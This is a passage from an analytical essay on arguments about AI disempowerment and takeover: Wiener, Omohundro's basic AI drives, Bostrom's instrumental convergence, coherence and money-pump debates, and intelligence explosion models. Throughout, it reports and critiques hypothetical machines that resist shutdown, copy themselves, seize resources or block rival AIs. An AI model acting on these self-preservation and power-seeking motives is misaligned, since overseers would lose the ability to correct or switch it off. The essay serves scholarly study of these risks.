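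The machines in this economy don't seek power, and they needn't be more intelligent than people in general, as long as firms that rely on them grow faster. Nobody else has become poorer, since the other firms' business has grown to more than seven times its original size. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people are better off but control a shrinking part of what happens. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

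The figures depend heavily on the difference in growth. If the delegating firms grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 5, they would have only about 15 per cent of the economy after a century. A growing share for these firms would not in itself put machines in control, because people may still own the firms and could in principle dismiss the machines. But each owner has a reason not to go first, because a firm that dismissed its machines would grow by 2 per cent a year while its rivals grew by 5, and after ten years it would be a quarter smaller than if it had kept them.

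A government could change that by moving about 2.6 per cent of the delegating firms' business to the others each year, which would keep the delegating share at 10 per cent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out such responses because they describe feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, as though people would not resist. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, to the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

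Jedlička's history also weakens his argument, because the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as he largely concedes. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipated resistance. They argue that a government with AI police could stop unrest before it became serious, and that a country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't. The point about police applies only late in the process, once a government has automated its security forces, and it doesn't explain why people would have allowed that. Competition between countries applies from the beginning, so it is the better reply. In the example, a country that imposed the levy might lose business to one that didn't.

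*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues against the hope that governments, markets and culture will keep one another in check. If a government taxes AI firms to support people who have lost their jobs, the problem moves from the economy to the state, because those people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more confident, arguing that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. The two disagree about how much power voting gives people when the government can manage without their work.

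Even heavy dependence on machines needn't be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo tries to explain why they couldn't regain it. In Sahoo's account, institutions come to see human judgement as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People then lose the skills they no longer use, including those they would need to challenge the machines' decisions. Each step is plausible, but institutions can interrupt the process. Airlines, for example, can make pilots practise flying by hand. The engineers who ran the electricity grid could have done something similar, at some cost, before the last of them retired.

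Other critics question how Kulveit and colleagues describe the starting point and the end point. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, the danger may be closer than the argument implies, but people also have less influence to lose. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shares our aims, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. That may be right about the results, but people who can't take back control will have no remedy if they are wrong about the AI.

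A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks that corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, would solve the problem. This is close to Good's docility condition. A docile machine would tell each firm in the example how to take back control, but a firm that did so would still lose a quarter of its size in ten years. Docility does help a government that wants to act for everyone to enforce the levy without resistance, but the government still has to decide to impose it.

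## The view that the arguments rest on an unstated premise about goals

People can lose control of a power grid or a government to machines that pursue nothing, by handing over the work and forgetting how to do it. A machine that seizes control has to act against people who could stop it, which makes sense only if it is pursuing something. Turing didn't say what a machine might pursue, and Good's scattered remarks about aims don't settle the question. If either man expected machines to take control for themselves, his argument needs the further premise that the machines will pursue something and that human control will get in the way.

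### Wiener's warning about purpose

Unlike Turing and Good, their contemporary Norbert Wiener made the machine's purpose the centre of his argument. Wiener, who had helped to define purpose in 1943 using torpedoes as an example, lectured in Chicago in December 1959, a year after Good's lecture on the intelligence explosion. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

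Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program. The simplest game-playing machines score each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and play the move with the highest score. A learning machine also goes back over past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen all the factors in the score, but he couldn't foresee the program's strategy.

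Wiener thought people might work out what a machine was doing too late, because machines act much faster than people understand them. If somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He compared such machines with the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", whose owner wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for the death of his son.

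Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we must make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The Marginalian (2019) quotes a similar worry from his 1964 writing, that people must ask a machine the right questions in advance without fully understanding how it will answer them.

Wiener's argument depends on the factory's objective. If its purpose were to fill orders rather than to make as many bottles as possible, it could run just as fast without ruining anybody. But Wiener gave the factory no reason to resist its owner. It keeps making bottles because the owner finds out too late, and it would stop if he pulled the switch.

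Wiener came closer to Turing and Good in a passage on slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. He wrote that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his less intelligent Roman master, and that the dominance by machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines improve. But Wiener didn't explain where a machine would get wishes of its own, which the Greek slave had before anyone enslaved him.

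Wiener did not take the answer from utility theory either. He wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games might suggest how game-playing machines work but "does not actually describe them". The theory assumes players who can work out every line of play, whereas real machines, like Admiral Nelson, rely on an opponent's record. Wiener was rejecting their theory of games, not their theorem about utility, but his warning uses neither. His bottle factory example needs no mathematics beyond a numerical objective.

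### Why a chess robot would guard its switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a reason for a machine to resist, which the earlier arguments lacked. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies, which he called drives.

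In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, he says that a robot built only to play chess will resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources unless its designers are very careful. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies to any goal and any way of building the system.

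Utility theory plays a large part in Omohundro's talk. A machine that can rewrite its own program might accidentally change its goals, so a machine that loves books could end up burning them. To prevent this, he argues, it will want to state its goals clearly. If it has several, such as playing both chess and checkers, it must also decide how much each is worth. He therefore expects it to write its goals down as a utility function and guard that function against changes, except in a few odd cases. For example, a machine might add a taste for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from harming it.

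Omohundro's argument that a robot will protect itself needs none of this. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and you won't play any once you are turned off, you should try to stay on. He said that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding it. The sentence contains no probabilities or numbers, and the machine doesn't have to compare chess with anything else.

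In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the reasoning more general. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any person might have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

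Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and he doesn't require consistent preferences. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires only that an agent have a final goal that extends some way into the future. The agent can often do more to achieve that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself. He thinks a program may have more reason to preserve its goals than itself, since copies of it can pursue the same goals. A sand-counting machine might let people switch it off if it knew that a copy would go on counting.

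One of Bostrom's footnotes concerns a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Even this modest goal can lead the machine to acquire resources without limit if it maximises expected utility. Suppose that it has made the paperclips and is 99 per cent sure that all 32 meet the specification, and that each inspection would remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The next inspection would raise its confidence by 0.9 percentage points and the one after that by 0.09. Because the gains never reach zero, the machine will go on inspecting, and acquiring resources to inspect with, unless another action has a higher expected utility. It would stop if it only had to be 99 per cent sure.

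Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that a superintelligent machine would want to survive even if it had no survival instinct, because its goals would probably go unachieved if it were gone. They argue that it would also want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, because it might have to share the universe's resources with the rival. It might have to act early, since people would decide when to build the rival. The survival argument assumes only that the machine has some goal it would leave unfinished, while the resource argument makes the stronger assumption that the machine has a preference no finite amount of resources would satisfy.

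### The money pump

Omohundro and Yudkowsky also used the coherence argument to conclude that advanced machines will have utility functions, whatever their designers intend. The argument is that an agent with incoherent preferences can be led into sure losses, most simply by a money pump, a series of trades that brings it back to where it started with less money.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. In one version of the story, she can have any of three contracts:

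- A: a full professorship at $5,000 a year
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C because an extra $500 doesn't make up for a lower rank, but she prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 does. The dean charges $20 for each exchange, which is too little to affect any of these preferences.

1. She holds A, and pays $20 to exchange it for C.
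2. She prefers B to C, so she pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays $20 to exchange B for A.

She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. If her preferences stay the same, the dean can start again, and ten rounds will cost her $600. No utility function fits her preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

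Yudkowsky extends this reasoning in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator who has a limited budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, but turns down ten dialysis machines that would save 30 people for the same total cost. To avoid this waste, he has to spend roughly as if every life had the same price, even if he would be horrified to hear anyone name the figure.

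Yudkowsky calls Robert's original plan a dominated strategy, because another strategy does strictly better by Robert's own standards. He claims that a family of theorems shows that an agent that doesn't pursue dominated strategies behaves as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities. He grants that perfect consistency usually takes too much computing. But he argues that if people can't catch a powerful machine wasting what it values, they may as well think of it as having consistent preferences.

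Robert's price for a life follows from his wish to save lives, and that wish doesn't come from the theorem. He also has a reason to keep his job before anybody calculates the price, since he can't spend the hospital's money if it fires him.

### Whether avoiding losses takes a utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that the coherence argument proves too little. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can assign values to whole histories of what the machine does. A robot that only twitches is then a perfect maximiser, as *cat* was, and it still won't guard its switch. Even the professor's trades maximise a function that gives the highest value to going round in circles.

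Defenders can answer by restricting what the utility function may value. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) considers a simple world in which each action has one definite result, and places values only on the state of that world at some final time. Twitches along the way then matter only if they change the final state. Suppose a machine turns a red world blue when it could have left it red, and turns a blue world red when it could have left it blue. No strict preference between a red ending and a blue one explains both choices. With this restriction, fitting a utility function is a test that some machines fail. But the restriction also assumes that the machine cares about how the world ends up rather than about what it does on the way, which is a premise about goals.

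The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He goes through the theorems that people cite and finds none that states what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect a utility function with conditions on preferences and don't involve losses. The "Dutch book" results concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

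Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what he calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to assign equal numbers to any two options when she prefers neither. The album's number would then have to equal both the egg's number and the higher number for the egg with the dollar.

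A dealer might try to exploit the gap. The woman holds the egg and a dollar, and he offers her the album for both. She has no preference, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If she accepts again, she has lost a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't compel her to accept, and Thornley gives a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, she never chooses anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She has already given up the egg with the dollar, so she refuses the egg alone. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can work out what she would do at each stage.

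This reply doesn't help the professor, whose preferences run in a circle, but it does block the step from "the machine avoids sure losses" to "the machine has a utility function". Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions all assume completeness, so they fail against an agent with incomplete preferences.

One defender of Yudkowsky complains, in a review of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, that critics attack the wrong theorem, since the essay never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern's. That answers some critics, but Thornley's objection also applies to the complete class theorem. A better reply is that the woman who refuses the egg now behaves just as if she preferred the album to it. If she fills a gap in her preferences this way whenever a choice comes up, her policy is hard to distinguish from a new preference, and over time she may come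 to look very much like a maximiser.

But how she fills the gap depends on what she was offered first. If the dealer had first given her the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar, the same policy would later make her refuse to swap the egg for the album alone. No fixed values for the egg and the album would predict her choices in both cases. An agent with many gaps could avoid every sure loss and still behave quite differently from a maximiser.

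In a paper on exploitation that Harris summarises, Bales rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what such a maximiser would do. Bales's argument against the second claim relies on continuity, the condition that fails for an ethical system forbidding any risk of killing. A machine with that system would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of a death, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. These payments may be extravagant, but each one buys the machine a little safety, so it hasn't been led into a sure loss.

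Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt the first claim. He considers agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability, which a bookmaker could exploit with a Dutch book. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and saves effort. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to look for every possible weakness and remove it, but he accepts that it will leave a weakness alone if the repair would take too many resources. The two therefore disagree less than they seem to, and neither gives a reason to expect a machine to make itself perfectly consistent when its time would be better spent on something else.

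Bales suggests that, for predicting what advanced AI will do, it is sometimes more important to work out what sort of goals it will develop, if any, than to find the right formal model of how it makes decisions.

### Whether most goals call for the same means

Instrumental convergence doesn't need the coherence argument, but critics have also found problems with it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's definition treats two claims as one: that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that agents will pursue those things. Stealing a million pounds would help most people achieve most of their goals, yet few people try it. They may fear prison, think it wrong or never consider it. A machine might likewise have some use for power and not seek it, because the drawbacks of trying would outweigh the benefits or because trying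 would conflict with something else it cared about.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that she is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

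A small example shows where this kind of bias comes from. Suppose the world could end up in one of four ways. If Sia lets people switch her off, she gets one particular outcome for certain. If she stays on, she can pick any of the other three. How much she likes each outcome is random and independent of the rest, so her favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, and she does better by staying on three times out of four. With 99 outcomes to pick from instead of three, she would do better by staying on 99 times out of 100.

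Gallow's conclusions depend on how many outcomes each choice leads to and on drawing Sia's desires independently. In a later discussion, he explains that Sia can have desires about worlds in which she never existed, and can even want to die. He adds that by a bias he means only that a choice is more probable than it would be by chance, and the difference could be very slight. His assumption that her desires are independent is the most doubtful part of the model, since someone who likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like a world with a thousand and one. Real machines' goals also won't be picked at random, because developers will train them to do what customers want. The share of all possible goals that favour survival may therefore be weak evidence about the goals these machines end up with.

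*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a position between Bostrom and his critics. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that the claim may not predict much, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. For example, a large army is power to a machine that wants territory but mostly an expense to one that wants to prove theorems. The claim predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve.

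In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler dispute one item on Bostrom's list, denying that a rational agent must try to keep its goals. Suppose a machine catalogues beetles, and tonight it will change its goal to cataloguing moths. Bostrom would expect it to resist the change, because beetles will go uncatalogued. Southan and colleagues reply that the machine can give up its goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it catalogues beetles while it wants to and no longer wants to after the change.

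One commenter in an online discussion of the paper replied that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, as people roughly do. A machine that wants beetles catalogued next year, even if its goal has changed by then, has a reason today to prevent that change, but a machine that wants only to pursue whatever goal it has at the time does not. The difference is in what the goal covers, which a machine's skill at choosing means doesn't determine. This also matters for shutdown. A robot that wants only to play well whenever it is playing loses nothing if somebody turns it off between games, while one that wants more games to be played loses something.

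### One lasting aim

If utility theory isn't needed to explain why a machine would resist shutdown, a much simpler set of assumptions should be enough:

1. The machine has an aim that concerns the world and extends into the future.
2. It believes that people will prevent it from achieving that aim if they switch it off.
3. It can see something it could do to stop them.
4. It does what it believes will serve its aim, unless something else it cares about stands in the way.

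A machine that meets all these conditions will try to stay on, unless it cares about something that conflicts with staying on. It can meet them without comparing every pair of outcomes or assigning a number to any outcome.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects to Omohundro that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves it searches. However much computing power we give the program, it won't consider guarding its off switch, because that isn't a move in chess. This is right about an ordinary chess program. But Omohundro's robot is supposed to act in the physical world and to care whether games take place there, so he has assumed a different kind of goal, which is easy to miss because both machines are said to play chess.

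Turing's learning machine, with its crude voting rule, fails at a later step because its index of past results has no record of what happened while it was off. Even if the schoolmaster had taught it to value something that lasts, it couldn't infer that being shut down would prevent that. It might make that inference once it had worked out a better rule for itself.

A machine can meet all four conditions and still have incomplete preferences. For example, a machine that looks after frozen seeds and old sound recordings might rank one outcome above another only if more of one kind survive and no fewer of the other. Given a choice between saving 100 seed samples with 50 recordings and saving 50 seed samples with 100 recordings, it would have no preference, and adding one seed sample to either option wouldn't create a preference. It would therefore have a preferential gap, and no utility function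 would represent its preferences.

Now suppose its operators plan to switch it off, after which everything will spoil. If it stays on, it will save 80 samples and 80 recordings. That is better on both counts than saving nothing, so it has a reason to stop the operators.

The missing numbers matter only if the machine would lose something it values by resisting shutdown. Suppose that resisting would save 80 samples but only 10 recordings, because the struggle with the operators would damage the rest. If the machine shut down peacefully, the staff could rescue 20 recordings but no samples. The machine then has no preference between resisting and giving in, and it might do either. If it valued a sample and a recording equally, it would resist, because resisting would save 90 items instead of 20.

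A machine can meet the four conditions without maximising expected utility, though a defender of utility theory might say that the conditions assume it. A machine does maximise expected utility, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, if it has a single aim that it either achieves or doesn't and it always does whatever makes success most likely. Such a machine fits Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system. But a less thorough machine also has a reason to resist being switched off if it can tell that it will certainly fail once it is off and might succeed if it stays on, even if it is very bad at comparing a 60 per cent chance with a 70 per cent chance.

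Sharadin raises a related difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, which is that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more likely, the account must specify the alternative used for comparison. For avoiding shutdown, the alternative is usually clear, because a machine that is shut down does nothing more. It is less clear for acquiring resources. A second computer might help the chess robot play more games, or it might alarm the owner into dismantling the robot.

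Having a utility function isn't enough to make a machine resist being switched off. A machine could satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and still give the highest utility to being off by midnight, in which case it would help its operators turn it off.

Completeness matters again when somebody tries to build a machine that won't resist shutdown. Thornley has proposed training machines to have a preferential gap between courses of action that end in shutdown at different times. Such a machine would still prefer good work to bad over any given period, but it wouldn't give up anything to make the period longer. If the coherence argument were sound, a capable enough machine would close the gap, and the design would fail when people most needed it. The dispute about money pumps therefore matters more to whether this remedy will last than to whether the danger exists.

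Good's remedy was to give machines the aim of serving human beings. This is a lasting aim about the world, and a machine can't serve anyone once it is off, so on Omohundro's reasoning such a machine has the same motive as the chess robot to prevent people from switching it off. It would meet the docility condition only if it counted letting people control it as part of serving them, or cared about that separately, and Good didn't say that it would do either.

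## Whether an intelligence explosion requires a machine with goals of its own

Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and concludes that an intelligence explosion would happen. This conclusion would follow if he added two premises, that someone or something sets the machine to work on designing machines and that each improvement makes the next one possible.

The views described so far differ first on who sets the machine to work. If a machine would design successors only if it wanted them, Good needs a theory of machine goals before he can begin to argue that a takeover would follow. But an intelligence explosion could happen without any machine wanting anything if people can tell the machine to design its successors.

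### Where goals enter the argument

In his 2010 reconstruction, Chalmers made the missing premises explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that, by at least as much as the cleverest person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
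2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater intervenes at some stage.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers assumes that anyone who can do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Defeaters can be situational, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational, which means a lack of desire to build the next machine or a desire to prevent it.

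Goals therefore matter to the argument because of the motivational defeaters, which he considers the most likely obstacle. People might ban the research. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers built it to, or because, like Good's selfish machine, it saw that a successor was not in its interests. He accepts the reply that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better machines would be enough, but only if that machine came first, because otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

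But the motivation can come entirely from people. When Chalmers discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, somebody asked whether the government might try to prevent AI+ because of the risks. The cadets and staff agreed that it would not, since a foreign power might then develop it first. A laboratory could use a design machine the way people use a pocket calculator, which adds when somebody presses the keys even though it has no wish to add.

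Chalmers considers machines that answer questions or carry out tasks but have no goals of their own. He thinks they might be safer in responsible hands, but expects them to be limited, and any intelligence explosion involving them to be "correspondingly limited". He also expects people to build autonomous machines eventually, if only by copying human brains. He doesn't explain why a machine that improved learning algorithms on request would run out of improvements sooner than one that did so to serve its own goals.

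### Improvement as a service

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that self-willed machines have no natural role in an intelligence explosion. In his alternative, "comprehensive AI services", AI research consists of tasks such as preparing data, proposing a learning method and testing it, and machines can take over these tasks as they took over translation. Developers then use the improved tools in their own research, which speeds up the next improvement. In a 2018 talk reproduced on the Effective Altruism website, he said that developers "will pounce on" each advance and that this was already happening. Eventually the services would include "the service of developing new services".

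In Drexler's account, the technology improves recursively, but no single machine has to rewrite itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. For Drexler, it would be something like a company or an industry, with people choosing what to develop next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models a whole research system rather than an isolated agent. In that model, the outcome depends on three factors, none of which is a goal of the machine: how much a better AI speeds up research, how much harder progress gets at the frontier, and how long each improvement takes to feed back into the research.

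Drexler thought that people would have much less reason to want self-modifying agents if services could do the same work. He didn't say that nobody would build such agents or that they would be harmless. A customer could still order an agent with a lasting goal, and a very capable development service might supply it.

Human direction also takes time. If machines can design and test a successor in one day and people then spend six days deciding whether to adopt it, fifty generations take 50 weeks. A rival that skips the review completes them in 50 days. The review doesn't prevent the explosion, and the delay gives the organization a reason to drop it, much as competition rewards firms that delegate their main decisions to machines. Drexler's account shows that an explosion can start under human direction, but not that it would remain under human direction.

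### What each generation gains

Setting the machine to design better machines achieves little if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The argument for an intelligence explosion rules this out by assuming what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the argument's most crucial assumption. It might fail, he says, if a 10 per cent gain led to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

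The table compares that case with a constant gain of 10 per cent, and with gains that shrink more slowly: 10 per cent, then a half, a third and a quarter of that 10 per cent, and so on. The starting level is 1.

| Generations | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

With a constant gain, the fiftieth machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the starting point. With halving gains, no machine gets much beyond 1.21 times, however many generations follow. In the middle column, intelligence grows without limit, but it would take about 300 billion billion generations to reach 117 times the starting point. All three series begin with a 10 per cent gain, and the two with shrinking gains are still identical after two generations, so we can tell little from a few early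 successes about how the process will end.

Faster machines could shorten the wait. Chalmers imagines a machine that takes two years to produce a successor 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. The next generation takes one year, the next six months, and so infinitely many generations would fit into four years. He accepts that physics rules this out. The fiftieth generation would have about a ten-millionth of a second to do its design work. Greater speed would not raise the limit of the halving series, because the machines would only approach 1.21 sooner.

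The result also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If one measure grows by 10 per cent a generation, its logarithm grows by the same small amount each time, so growth on that scale is steady, not explosive. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. He also shows that the argument does not need a single measure of intelligence. It needs some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Without that link, better programmers might build better programmers indefinitely but improve little at other tasks, such as making peace.

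His case for proportionality relies partly on a comparison between Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability is relatively small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. This example covers only one step, so it doesn't show whether someone as far above Turing as Turing was above the average would have made a further advance of the same size.

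### What the past suggests about returns

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) put the same problem in economic terms. A machine can use its intelligence to get more computing power or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent. The outcome depends on the return on that investment. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, the progress of computer chips and the history of chess programs. Human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, for example, and natural selection produced them in a few million years. If extra brainpower had brought sharply diminishing returns, selection would presumably have needed much more time or much bigger brains to produce human intelligence.

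This is some evidence that there is no barrier just below human level, but it's weaker evidence about levels above that. Natural selection also didn't get better at improving brains as the brains improved, so it isn't an example of the feedback Good had in mind. Yudkowsky didn't claim to have settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believes in and say which curves the historical record rules out.

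Bostrom made a more definite argument, in which the speed of improvement equals the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. Suppose that people put in constant effort and machine intelligence doubles every 18 months. The same effort gains twice as much when the machine is twice as intelligent, so recalcitrance must halve with each doubling. When the machine takes over the work, each doubling of its intelligence also doubles the effort. Improvement becomes four times as fast, and the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5 and so on, and all of them fit within three years.

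Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the growth assumptions behind such arguments lack support. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, he thinks it is a mistake to treat the 18-month doubling in hardware as a doubling in intelligence. Over the last fifty years, each improvement in hardware has added less intelligence than the one before, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising. If so, Bostrom's calculation assumes a trend that didn't exist.

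Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Besides diminishing returns, he argues that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that machines face physical limits, that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it, and that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually good evidence. None of these makes an explosion impossible, and he doesn't call diminishing returns decisive. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, and he finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has met it.

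Economists have found similar trends in other industries and concluded that "research productivity is falling sharply", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. It also reports a reply by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who argue that growth can still explode if the returns to research diminish slowly enough. AI workers, unlike human ones, can be bought with profits. If doubling the number of machines doubles what they produce, and the extra research makes every machine 30 per cent more productive, total output rises 2.6 times and can pay for more than twice as many machines. But if a shortage of electricity means that twice the machines produce only 1.4 times as much, total output rises only 1.4 × 1.3 = 1.82 times, and the process slows down. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

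### A threshold for acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback must be. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. Higher efficiency affects further progress directly, since old ideas can help or hinder the search for new ones. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with research. They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Progress speeds up by itself, with no extra staff or computing power, if

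direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose, using invented figures, that the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.8, and the effect of capability on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If AI became more useful to researchers and the effect of capability on research rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and growth would accelerate.

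Cunningham and colleagues use the model to criticise Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent it. But they define an intelligence explosion as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time, while Good claimed only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. With a total of 0.8 and initial growth of 10 per cent a year, efficiency would still be 32 times higher after 50 years, although annual growth would have fallen to 5 per cent. If capability grew as fast as efficiency, that might be enough for Good's claim.

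Their estimate for real systems uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. They call the calculation rough and add that the figure has been rising lately, so the threshold might not be far off.

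Crossing the threshold might bring only a short burst of progress. AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and some of that work has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which machines become much better at improving algorithms but not at most other valuable work. Algorithms would then quickly become more efficient, while the economy, and perhaps the balance of power between people and machines, would change much less.

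### AI research in late 2026

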